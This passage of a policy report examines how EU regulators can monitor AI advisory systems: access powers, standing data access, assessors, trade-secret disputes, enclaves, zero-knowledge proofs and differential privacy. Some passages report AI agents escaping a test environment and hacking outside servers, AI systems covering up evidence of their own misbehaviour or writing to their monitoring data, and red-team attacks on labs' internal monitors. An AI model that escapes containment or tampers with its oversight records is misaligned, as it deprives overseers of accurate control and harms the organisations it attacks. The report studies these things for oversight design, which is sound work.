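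The Office can also order an operator to explain its AI system, give access to it, and keep any data needed to assess compliance. Retention orders matter a great deal if operators delete logs after six months. A regulator that suspects a breach should probably issue one first, because the operator can answer questions later but cannot restore deleted records.

However, the Office may use information it collects under these powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. Suppose its staff were investigating a chatbot's transparency and found a memo about steering users towards products that paid a commission. They could use the memo to prove a breach of the Act, but this restriction seems to prevent them from using it to enforce a separate fiduciary duty. A legislature that wants regulators to enforce such a duty would have to give them access for that purpose.

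Article 77 covers public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities. According to the old and new wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* page, these bodies used to have a right to request documentation on certain high-risk systems and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Now they request it from that authority, which gets it from the company if necessary. This adds a step but widens what they can request from documentation to "any information or documentation", in machine-readable form. If the documents do not settle whether someone has broken the law, the body can ask the authority to organise technical tests of the system. The authority must do so "within a reasonable time", with no firm deadline. Article 78 requires everyone who receives material under Articles 74 and 77 to keep it confidential.

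### The gap before December 2027

The Omnibus delayed the duties that many of these powers exist to enforce. The high-risk rules, including the duties to document systems and log events, start on 2 December 2027 at the earliest. The access powers in Articles 74, 75 and 77 were not delayed, so they apply from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. Regulators therefore have the right to see this documentation at least sixteen months before any provider has to produce it.

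Some systems will stay exempt for longer, because the European Union applies the high-risk rules to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant starting date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, and the Act's outright prohibitions apply to everyone. But a lender that started using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and didn't change its design could run it for years without having to give a regulator this access. The system's decisions could still drift as applicants and their data change.

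### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office has separate powers over companies that provide general-purpose models, and it has already used these powers. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), from the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, and require companies to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

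The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, found the requests more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

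The companies the EU AI Office has questioned include OpenAI and Anthropic, which it questioned after AI agents hacked into outside organisations during the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the Office acted after it judged the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient. The Euronews report, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), raises the question of whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

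By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk also summarises an open letter in which campaigners and researchers urged the EU to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies tell it, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

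This record is short, and hacking incidents are easier to notice than disloyal advice. But it suggests that a regulator with legal powers can send questions quickly. In this case, the Office did so within about three weeks of acquiring its powers. Getting enough information to act on takes longer. Three months after its first requests, the Office was still asking questions about incidents that had already made headlines.

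### Reports on a schedule

A periodic reporting duty requires the operator to send figures on fixed dates, even if nobody suspects a breach. The regulator doesn't have to know when to ask, and it needs only enough staff to read the reports. But the operator usually decides how to calculate the figures, and the regulator may receive them long after a breach begins.

Periodic reports are a poor substitute for a duty to report incidents promptly. Suppose an operator reports every 90 days and takes the full 30 days it is allowed to file. If a breach begins at a random point in the period, an average of 45 days remain before the period ends, so the report arrives about 75 days after the breach begins. In the booking example, where the operator noticed the problem and reported it, the delay was 33 days.

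Averages can also hide a recent change. If the fund assistant recommends its owner's fund in 20% of cases for the first 80 days of the period and in 26% for the last ten, the average for the whole period is

(80 × 20% + 10 × 26%) / 90 ≈ 20.7%.

With 1,000 cases a day, a rise of 0.7 percentage points puts the rate about five standard errors above the baseline. Most readers would ignore a rise that small, but a regulator that did the calculation would notice it. Daily figures would make the jump obvious to anyone.

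Regulators can compare companies only if the companies measure the same things. But the European Union's Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a common template for the monitoring plans that providers of high-risk systems must write. The Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The flexibility is useful because a credit-scoring system and a medical device need different checks, but it also lets providers leave out measures that would make them look bad.

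### Standing access

With standing access, a law or licence establishes the connection once, and the regulator can then run a query at any time. For the fund assistant, the most useful query would return the number of comparable cases each day and the share in which the assistant recommended the owner's fund, for each version of the system. A regulator that ran this query weekly would probably notice within about a week if the share jumped from 20% to 26%, without reading anyone's conversation.

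Articles 74, 75 and 77 do not give regulators this kind of access to live monitoring data. Providing it would not be especially difficult technically for an operator that already calculates these figures. The larger burden would be staff time, because someone would have to investigate every false alarm. Software could do some of the sorting.

The main weakness of standing access is that the operator builds the interface. The operator could connect the regulator to a cleaned copy of the data, or define "comparable case" to exclude unfavorable cases. It could also infer what the regulator suspects from the queries the regulator runs. The regulator can make cheating risky by checking a few answers against records the operator does not control, such as users' own copies of their conversations or a broker's list of orders. The regulator could also ask for the individual log entries behind a figure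 and check them against the hashes the operator deposited earlier.

The AI system, as well as its operator, may have a reason to alter the monitoring data. METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI systems, warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour. It wants companies to treat the tools that record their AI's actions as critical to security. If an AI system can write to its own monitoring data, the regulator could read false figures even from an honest company.

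### Examiners inside the company

Examiners who work at the company can ask follow-up questions and watch how staff handle an alarm. They can also test the monitoring system, which is a better way to learn whether it works than reading documents. For example, they can plant an invented case in which the assistant recommends its owner's fund without disclosing the conflict, and see whether anyone notices.

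Outside experts can find vulnerabilities in an AI company's internal safeguards within a few weeks. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking a subset of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Later, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and also found several. The work took about 15 working days of expert time at Anthropic and 30 at OpenAI.

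The cost of these exercises is encouraging, but the testers were not regulators and the companies had let them in. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that an Anthropic staff member initiated the first one. A company under suspicion would be less helpful. It could limit which systems the examiners see, or have a lawyer sit in on every conversation.

The AI Act allows visits but does not place examiners permanently in a company. Under powers the EU added in 2026, AI Office officials can enter a company's premises, examine and copy its records, question staff, and seal rooms or files during the inspection. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if appropriate. But officials can enter only premises in the EU, and the company's engineers or monitoring staff may work elsewhere. For a company based outside the EU, the Office's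 power to inspect remotely may be more useful.

Some countries require a court's permission before officials can enter business premises. The Office must apply for permission there, and may also apply as a precaution where the law is unclear. The judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask why the Office suspects a breach, how serious the breach would be, and how the people it wants to inspect were involved. The judge cannot decide whether the investigation is necessary or demand the Office's file. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review whether the Office's decision was lawful.

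Requiring regulators to explain their suspicions to a judge protects companies against speculative searches. But it suits a single visit better than continuous supervision, because a regulator that wants to inspect a company before it suspects anything has little to tell the judge. Permanent examiners would probably need a different legal basis, such as a condition of the licence that allows a company to give financial or medical advice.

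### Outside assessors

A regulator that lacks technical staff can rely on outside assessors. Under the amended AI Act, the AI Office may appoint independent experts and auditors to help it monitor compliance. The Act also requires an outside assessment of some high-risk systems before they go on the market. When such a system comes under the Office, the Commission appoints an officially designated assessor to carry it out. The provider pays the assessor directly, so the assessor may hesitate to upset it. As a check on this, the Commission can immediately withdraw the work from an assessor that does it badly.

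The value of an assessment depends on what the assessor can see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the one before. The levels are designed for testing whether a model could, for instance, help someone carry out a cyberattack, but they are also useful for thinking about loyalty.

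| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send it prompts and read its answers and reasoning, with safety filters on or off | Its standing instructions and tools, the company's safeguards, and outlines of its training data and test results | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Retrain it on the assessor's own data; see how likely it was to choose each word | How the company configured its tools and ran its own tests | At least 20 working days |
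| AL3 | Read and change its internal calculations | Full internal test reports, the contents of the training data, the design of the software around the model | More than 20 working days |

An assessor with AL1 access could already test the fund assistant by repeating clients' requests with the ownership of the funds swapped, and could read its standing instructions for signs of favouritism. AL2 could make the test more precise because, for a short answer, the assessor could read the probability of each fund's name directly instead of estimating it from hundreds of repeated requests. Only AL3 gives access to full internal reports, which are the closest match to the analyses that mattered in the Schwab case.

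None of the three levels includes the commissions an operator earns, the rules it uses to rank products, or the monitoring data from real users. These omissions are reasonable in a scheme for testing dangerous capabilities, but a regulator could not copy the scheme unchanged into a law on fiduciary duties. An assessor with complete access to the model might still not know that the operator earns 2% on one fund and nothing on the others.

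Companies do not consistently provide even the lowest level of access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of two Claude models in 2025 had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues find that companies have given evaluators some of the access in AL2, such as retraining, but that nobody has tried AL3's access to internal calculations on a model its developer keeps private. They think companies could readily provide AL2. They relied on public information, so some evaluators may have had more access than was disclosed.

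More access also creates more risk and work for the company. Evaluators could leak trade secrets or take what they learn at one company to a competitor. The company's staff have to supervise them and set up safeguards. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically and one employee who handles all the evaluators' requests.

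### What assessors may publish

Access is of limited use to the public if the company controls what the assessor says afterwards. METR negotiated unusually good terms for its 2026 report, which assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning. Each also answered questions about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering all four. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and received a draft one week before METR planned to publish.

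The companies also kept a lot of control. Any of them could have left the exercise without anyone announcing it, as long as it had not yet approved the release of its private information. They could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR depends on good relations with the companies, and says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

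The right to withdraw silently is probably the most serious of these concessions. A reader who sees four companies in the report cannot tell whether a fifth joined and then withdrew when the findings looked bad. An accreditation scheme could easily fix this by requiring the assessor to tell the regulator whenever a company withdraws. It could also require the assessor to give the regulator the unredacted report, so the company's edits would affect only the public version.

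Evidence that a company withholds from the public can change an assessor's conclusion. On 20 October 2026 METR published a review of what Anthropic's August risk report said about misalignment, meaning AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. Some of the examples that METR saw were missing from the public version of the report, and they led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR was able to disclose this, and although outsiders have to take its word for it, that is much better than knowing nothing about the withheld evidence. A regulator could require every assessor to say whether withheld evidence made its assessment more or less favorable.

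Outside assessment also needs funding. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months for all its work, which includes evaluating monitoring systems and investigating incidents. Few organisations could raise as much, and a regulator that wanted accredited assessors for hundreds of companies would need steadier funding. The regulator could collect a levy from operators and use it to pay the assessors, which would prevent each company from choosing and paying its own.

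### Choosing between the arrangements

The times in this table are rough estimates for a company that cooperates reluctantly.

| Arrangement | Who starts it | What the regulator sees | Time to first evidence | Main cost | Easiest way to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents on request | Regulator, usually after it suspects something | Whatever it asks for, including design records | Weeks to months | The company's time | Narrow, late or bulky answers |
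| Periodic reports | Operator, on fixed dates | The operator's summary | Up to a full period, plus filing time | Writing and reading reports | Flattering measures and long averages |
| Standing access | Regulator, at any time | Whatever the interface exposes | Hours to days | Building the interface and checking false alarms | A cleaned copy of the data |
| Examiners inside the company | Regulator, sometimes with a court's permission | Systems, working papers and staff | Days once inside | Expert staff for each company | Keeping examiners away from some systems |
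| Accredited assessors | Regulator or company, by appointment | The model and the information agreed in advance | At least four weeks for thorough tests | Fees, supervision and security | A narrow assignment, redactions |

Standing access is the only one of the five that could catch a quiet breach within days without stationing anyone at the company. But it shows only a pattern, so the regulator would still need another way to find the cause.

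In the booking example, suppose a weekly query reveals the steering on day 8. The regulator orders the company to keep its records the same day, and demands its commission settings and change history within a week. It has the evidence on day 15. In the original example, it first heard of the problem on day 33, 18 days and 180,000 bookings later. An accredited assessor could meanwhile run the old and new versions of the agent on the same requests, but if that took 20 working days, the regulator would have to decide whether to act before the results arrived.

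Applying all of this to every operator would be wasteful. A start-up with a few thousand users produces too little data for daily statistics, and the cost of an interface might put it out of business. It could file simple reports and answer requests instead. Standing access makes more sense for assistants that advise millions of people. Examiners could visit those companies occasionally to check that the figures in the interface match what the company's own staff see.

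## Protecting trade secrets, security and user privacy

Each of these arrangements gives outsiders information that someone would rather keep confidential. A company that objects to an inspection can cite its trade secrets, the security of its systems and its users' privacy together, but these interests belong to different people, and a safeguard that protects one may do nothing for another.

| Material | Who could be harmed if it got out | How | Would giving it only to a regulator prevent the harm? |
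|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking formulas and training methods | The operator | Rivals copy them | Mostly, if the regulator keeps them secret |
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), alarm thresholds, known weaknesses in the monitor | The operator, users and the public | Thieves run the model without its safeguards, or attackers learn to avoid detection | Partly, because thieves can also attack the regulator |
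| Conversations and stored facts about users | Users, and other people they mention | Blackmail, embarrassment, a lost job, prosecution | Often not, because some users fear the state itself |
| Commissions and internal analyses of conflicts | The operator and its business partners | A weaker bargaining position, lost customers, lawsuits | Yes, apart from the lawsuits |

If the fund assistant's operator cited client privacy to withhold its commission rates from a regulator, the refusal would protect only the operator, because the rates contain no information about clients. The operator would make the opposite mistake if it disclosed clients' conversations as though they were its own property. It can choose to reveal its own trade secrets, but the duty of confidentiality doesn't let it waive confidentiality on its clients' behalf.

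Secrecy can also prevent cheating. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. Applicants who knew the exact scoring rules could write for the model instead of proposing better research. A fund company that knew the assistant's ranking formula could likewise aim for a high ranking instead of offering better funds. This risk is a good reason to keep the formula from the public, but not from a regulator.

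### Article 78 and staged access

The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets protects information that is not generally known in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and is subject to reasonable steps by its holder to keep it secret. A ranking formula would probably qualify. Schwab's analyses of what its cash holdings cost clients might have qualified too, since keeping them from clients was presumably worth money to Schwab. Calling something a trade secret therefore doesn't settle whether a regulator should read it.

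The AI Act's *Article 78* requires the Commission, national authorities, outside assessors and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess risks and exercise their powers. They must secure what they receive and delete it as soon as they no longer need it. They may still exchange information with each other and issue warnings.

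Article 78 does not give companies a right to refuse a lawful request. But a reluctant company could argue that a request goes beyond what is "strictly necessary", and the article sets no procedure or deadline for resolving the dispute.

Staged access reduces disputes because the regulator starts with the least sensitive material that could answer its question and asks for more only if that proves insufficient. The Act already treats source code this way, as a last resort after other tests. For the fund assistant, the first stage could be daily counts and commission rates, the second could be log entries from the suspicious period with clients' names removed, and the third could be a small number of full conversations. Allowing the operator ten days to object at each stage would add a month to the process. The regulator should therefore issue a retention order at the start and be able to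 skip stages in an emergency.

Regulators can also protect documents by reading them on site. When police, immigration or asylum authorities develop their own high-risk systems, Article 78 requires the technical documentation to stay on their premises. Staff of the supervising authority with the right security clearance can see it immediately on request, or obtain a copy. The same arrangement would suit a company's model weights, which a regulator rarely needs to take away.

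### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered who decides when a company and a member of the public disagree about secrecy. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When CK asked for the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but the score it sent her suggested very good credit.

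In October 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, thought the company had done enough, so CK went back to court. The second court's expert thought she needed the formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check the result, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Disclosing all this was a problem because the company regarded its method as a trade secret and the extra scores were other people's data.

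The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form the person can understand. Telling the person how different data would have changed the result may be enough. Handing over a complex formula is not, because most people could not understand it. A useful explanation can reveal much less than the formula, which reduces the conflict with secrecy.

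If the company believes the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or a court. That body then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

Under this procedure, an independent body reads the material before anyone argues about who else may see it. A legislature could sensibly follow the same sequence for monitoring data. But the ruling covers only a person's GDPR right to an explanation of an automated decision, and doesn't give regulators a general right of access.

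The ruling also leaves practical problems. A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, a law firm's summary, predicts more work for the authorities and further questions about when and how a company should consult them. CK's case was also very slow, with more than five years between the Austrian decision in her favour and the Court of Justice's ruling. The case then went back to the court in Vienna.

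### Whether companies claim too much secrecy

Gauci, who runs a Maltese law firm, argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that Article 78 makes secrecy too easy to claim. In Gauci's view, a company can often delay enforcement just by saying that something is confidential, while the authority has to fight for the right to see it. Gauci would give companies 30 days to justify such a claim, after which the authority would automatically see the material in a secure setting. An industry levy would pay for the secure facilities.

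Gauci's most useful point is that publishing a secret is very different from showing it to a regulator in confidence. A rival can't copy a formula that only a few officials have read, so most of the commercial harm that companies fear comes from publication or leaks.

The rest of Gauci's argument is less well supported. Gauci gives no example of a company using Article 78 to delay an investigation, and the access powers it accompanies began to apply only in August 2026. Article 78's necessity test limits what authorities may request and doesn't entitle companies to withhold information. Gauci also reads the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling as setting a presumption in favour of disclosure, but the Court required case-by-case balancing.

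Even so, companies have an incentive to overclaim, because claiming secrecy takes little effort and delay can be profitable. In CK's case, the Vienna court saw clear signs that what Dun & Bradstreet had told her was untrue, and she could not check it while the company kept its method secret. Gauci's 30 days are also a long wait in a case like the booking agent's, which would make another 300,000 bookings in that time. A better rule would require the company to give the material to the regulator immediately and leave the 30 days for arguing about who else may see it.

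### What employees may tell an assessor

Confidentiality rules also affect the employees who deal with outside assessors. In October 2026, OpenAI and three safety researchers it had dismissed, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, publicly disagreed about whether the three had broken such rules. The dispute followed a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI and that Balesni also worked on the investigation.

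Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) summarises a letter the three researchers published on 8 October. They wrote that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time" during the investigation, and that Korbak believed he was following them. They said Balesni had kept managers informed and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also denied leaking information to the press about how hard OpenAI's newest models were to monitor.

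Wang said that in her case, OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake.

CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told reporters that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, and denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. It also agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including that it keep its commitment to place outside safety auditors inside the company.

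Bot Mutiny found no report of an outside review of either account, and OpenAI has not disclosed what information it believes the three mishandled. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company was protecting a trade secret, a security weakness or somebody's privacy. Both sides could be partly right about Korbak and Balesni, since a company can have clear general policies on sensitive information but no clear rule for an unprecedented investigation.

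The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors much narrower access. Even if it didn't, employees who worry about losing their jobs may tell an assessor less than the contract allows. A letter to OpenAI from Rep. Casar's office had already objected that giving "hand-picked investigators" six days of supervised access did not amount to public release.

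Redaction terms like those METR negotiated for its 2026 report govern what an assessor publishes, so they would not settle a dispute about what employees may tell the assessor. Before the work begins, the company and the assessor need a written list of what employees may share and a named person who can decide doubtful cases within a day. The law could also protect employees who give accredited assessors information relevant to the assignment. A company that objected could take the matter to the regulator, much as Dun & Bradstreet had to submit its disputed trade secrets to an authority or court.

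### Running the regulator's test in an enclave

Technical methods can reduce how much confidential material anyone has to read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other to run a test inside a secure enclave. The developer doesn't reveal the model. The auditor doesn't reveal the questions, which the developer could otherwise use to train the model to pass. The procedure has five steps:

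1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. The enclave starts up with published software and creates an encryption key. Its hardware signs an attestation of which software is running.
3. The developer and the auditor check the attestation, encrypt the model and the test so that only the enclave can read them, and send them in.
4. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area where the model and the test code can't interfere with the rest of the software. It releases only one overall result.
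5. The hardware signs a record linking that result to the hashes of the model, code and questions, and the enclave publishes the record in a public log.

Users can then talk to the model in another enclave, which first checks that the model's hash matches the published record. Each answer comes with an attestation linking it to the tested model, so a user who receives a bad answer can give the regulator evidence that the test missed something.

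A regulator could use this method to test whether the fund assistant changes its recommendations when the ownership of the funds is swapped. Schnabl and colleagues tested models, but with some adaptation the operator could load its logs into the enclave instead. The regulator would then submit a query and receive only the daily count of recommendations. Someone independent would have to check the query first, because a badly or maliciously written one could return a client's conversation.

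The prototype ran a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit into Amazon's enclaves. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. The cost was $5.80 for 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. (Schnabl and colleagues give a ratio of 21.7, but their prices produce that figure only for an ordinary processor without an enclave.)

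A test of the fund assistant might use 1,000 requests in two versions, with 500 tokens for each answer, or a million tokens in total. The prototype would take more than six days and cost $58, compared with about 80 minutes and $1.20 on the graphics processor. The cost is trivial, but six days would add noticeably to response time. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with built-in enclave support to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. None of the vendors Ansari reviewed offered attestation yet, but Bicakci describes a Microsoft service that already runs a language model this way.

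Compression also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 59% to 51%. An optional step in the procedure proves that the compressed copy came from the full model, but not that both would recommend the same fund.

The other serious limit is the hardware, because everyone has to trust its manufacturer and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. In a side-channel attack, for example, an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing. Running the same test on several manufacturers' enclaves would make a result harder to fake, but it would also make a leak more likely, because an attacker could steal the model by breaking any one of them.

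A poor test isn't useful even on flawless hardware. Bicakci points out that attestation shows that the approved model and rules processed the original input, but not that the model made a good decision.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a hardware manufacturer. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, use the example of a bank that wants to prove its credit scores come from an approved model without revealing the model. The bank converts the model into a long series of additions and multiplications, called a circuit, and commits to it with a hash. For each score the auditor asks about, the bank then proves that it knows secret values w for which

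C(x, w) = y

Here C is the circuit, x is the public input and y is the score. The secret values w include the model's weights. The auditor can check the proof in a fraction of a second, even months later, without learning w. If the bank changes the model, the hash no longer matches.

Scaramuzza and colleagues measured how long such proofs take on a desktop computer:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one result |
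|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a simple statistical model | 110 | 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, depending on the proof system |
| Small neural network for credit data | 7,800 | 0.7 seconds |
| Five image-recognition networks | 415,000 to 3.5 million | About 7.8 seconds each |

Proving took almost the same time for all five image networks because the software padded their circuits to the same size, so the figures show little about how proving time would grow for a larger model. The Llama model in the enclave prototype has about 2,300 times as many parameters as the largest network in the table. Bicakci considers that the method still requires too much computation to be practical for language models with tens of billions of parameters.

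Proof times are more manageable for small models. An ordinary calculation with the logistic regression took about 5 millionths of a second, so a proof took roughly 100,000 times as long. But if the bank proved only a random 1% of its scores, the time averaged over all its scores would be about 6 milliseconds per score.

CK's dispute would have suited this method, since a credit-scoring formula may well be small enough for it. Dun & Bradstreet could have proved that the score it sent her came from applying the formula it had committed to to her data. If the score had been calculated any other way, the company could not have produced a valid proof. The proof would not have shown that the formula was fair, or that the phone company had received the same score.

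Scaramuzza and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap, in that a dishonest company could keep producing valid proofs about the approved model while serving customers a different one. They compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the cars' software behaved differently during emissions tests. Their solution is to combine the proofs with attestation of the running system, which again requires trusting the hardware.

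### Adding noise to counts

Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can hide the records behind an answer, but the answer itself can still reveal something about a user. If the assistant recommended the owner's fund to 260 clients, and the count falls to 259 when the query leaves out one particular client, the regulator learns that this client received the recommendation. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer.

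The method has a precise definition. Take any two sets of records that differ only in whether they include one person's data. A procedure is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every possible set of answers S,

P(answer falls in S with that person) ≤ e^ε × P(answer falls in S without that person)

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, the multiplier is e^0.1 ≈ 1.105, so including one person can make any answer at most about 10.5% more likely.

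The usual method for a count is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and has long tails. Its scale is the largest change one person could make to the count, divided by ε. If each user contributes one case and ε is 0.1, the scale is 1 / 0.1 = 10, and the standard deviation of the noise is √2 × 10 ≈ 14.

In the fund example, the assistant recommended the owner's fund in 200 of 1,000 cases before the update and 260 afterwards. As before, chance alone gives the count a standard error of about 12.6 cases. Adding the noise gives a combined standard error of

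√(12.6² + 14.1²) ≈ 19.

With the noise, the rise of 60 is therefore about 3.2 combined standard errors instead of 4.7, but the regulator can still see it. False alarms become more common because a Laplace distribution produces extreme values more often than a bell curve. With a threshold of three combined standard errors, about 0.37% of days would trigger a false alarm, nearly three times the rate without noise.

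The result depends heavily on the assumption that each user contributes one case. If a user could contribute five, the noise would have to be five times larger, with a standard deviation of about 71, and would obscure the rise. Noise also affects small operators more. With 100 cases, the rise would be only six, far less than the noise, while with 10,000 cases it would be 600 and the noise would hardly matter.

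Repeated questions weaken the protection. If a regulator asked for the same count 100 times and averaged the answers, the noise would shrink from 14 to 1.4, so the system should give the same noisy answer whenever someone repeats a question. The privacy loss also adds up across different questions about the same people. If the same clients appear in 30 daily counts at ε = 0.1, the total ε is 3, and the multiplier grows from 1.105 to about 20. The system should therefore also limit the total number of questions.

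A dishonest operator could also subtract 60 from the count and attribute the difference to the noise. An enclave running published code, rather than the operator, should therefore add the noise.

Differential privacy is unsuitable for detecting rare breaches because it is designed to hide whether any single case is in the records. A single transfer of data without consent can breach the duty of confidentiality, so a regulator needs exact log entries to enforce that duty.

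### When investigators need real conversations

With all of these methods, somebody has to choose the questions in advance. For example, a regulator in 2015 probably wouldn't have thought to ask for a zero-knowledge proof about Schwab's internal analyses.

Some breaches also require human judgment to identify. A count could show that long conversations with a companion chatbot are becoming more common among distressed users, but an investigator would have to read some of them to decide whether the chatbot was comforting people or encouraging their delusions. When software labels the conversations, someone has to check a sample of the labels against the originals. Removing names protects privacy only a little, since months of conversation about someone's job, family and illnesses can still identify them.

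Investigators can most easily obtain the conversations that users share when they complain, but these are unlikely to be typical. An investigator who needs a representative sample will have to read the conversations of some users who haven't agreed to it.

### Theft and state surveillance

If a regulator copied the logs of every large operator, it would hold records of people's debts, symptoms and confessions in one place, and thieves could steal them all in a single break-in. Police, tax or immigration officials might also want to search the data, and a later government could use it for purposes nobody intended when the regulator collected it. People who expect officials to read their conversations may stop asking an assistant about an illness or an abusive partner.

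Article 78 of the AI Act offers only partial protection. It requires authorities to take adequate cybersecurity measures and delete data they no longer need, but sets no fixed deadline for deletion. It doesn't require officials to get a warrant to read users' conversations, or authorities to record which officials read them. Its confidentiality rules don't override any duty to provide information under a member state's criminal law. The Commission and member states may also share confidential information with foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements.

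The best protection against theft is to avoid creating a central store of logs. Operators can keep the logs and let the regulator query them, so that the regulator copies only the records it needs for each case. Deposited hashes of the logs would guard against tampering.

A regulator should be able to obtain counts about large groups without a warrant, because waiting for one would remove most of the speed of standing access. It should need a warrant from a judge to read conversations that could identify someone. The warrant should name the suspected breach, the period and the maximum number of conversations. The users won't be in court and may not know about the request, so an independent lawyer should argue on their behalf. In an emergency, officials could read the conversations first and apply for a warrant within 48 hours, but they would have to delete everything if the judge refused.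 The booking agent would make another 20,000 bookings during a two-day wait for an ordinary warrant, but the regulator could keep collecting counts and records of commissions in the meantime.

The regulator also needs to log its own queries, recording who ran each one, why, and what it returned. It should keep this log in a hash chain and deposit the hashes with a separate body, such as the data protection authority. That body should read a sample of the queries, because the log won't expose misuse unless someone reviews it. It could also plant records of fictitious users and investigate anyone who opened one without a reason. The operator shouldn't see the queries until the case is over, since they could reveal what the regulator suspects.

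The regulator should set a date for deleting the evidence, such as the end of the last possible appeal, and the deletion should include backups and assessors' copies. The regulator can keep its findings and a hash of the evidence. If the case reopens, it could use the hash to check whether a conversation supplied by the operator or the user is the one it read before. The regulator should also tell users afterwards that it read their conversations, unless telling them would endanger an investigation.

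The strictest safeguard is a limit on the purposes for which a regulator may use the information, like the one that already applies to the AI Office. A legislature that added enforcement against fiduciary breaches to the permitted uses should continue to exclude everything else, such as tax and immigration enforcement.

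## Alerts and reporting deadlines

A regulator that needs a warrant to read conversations has to name a suspected breach to get one, and many of its suspicions will come from operators' reports. Laws set deadlines for these reports, some as short as 24 hours. But most deadlines start only when the operator knows about the problem, and most laws require a report only after serious harm.

### From alarm to report

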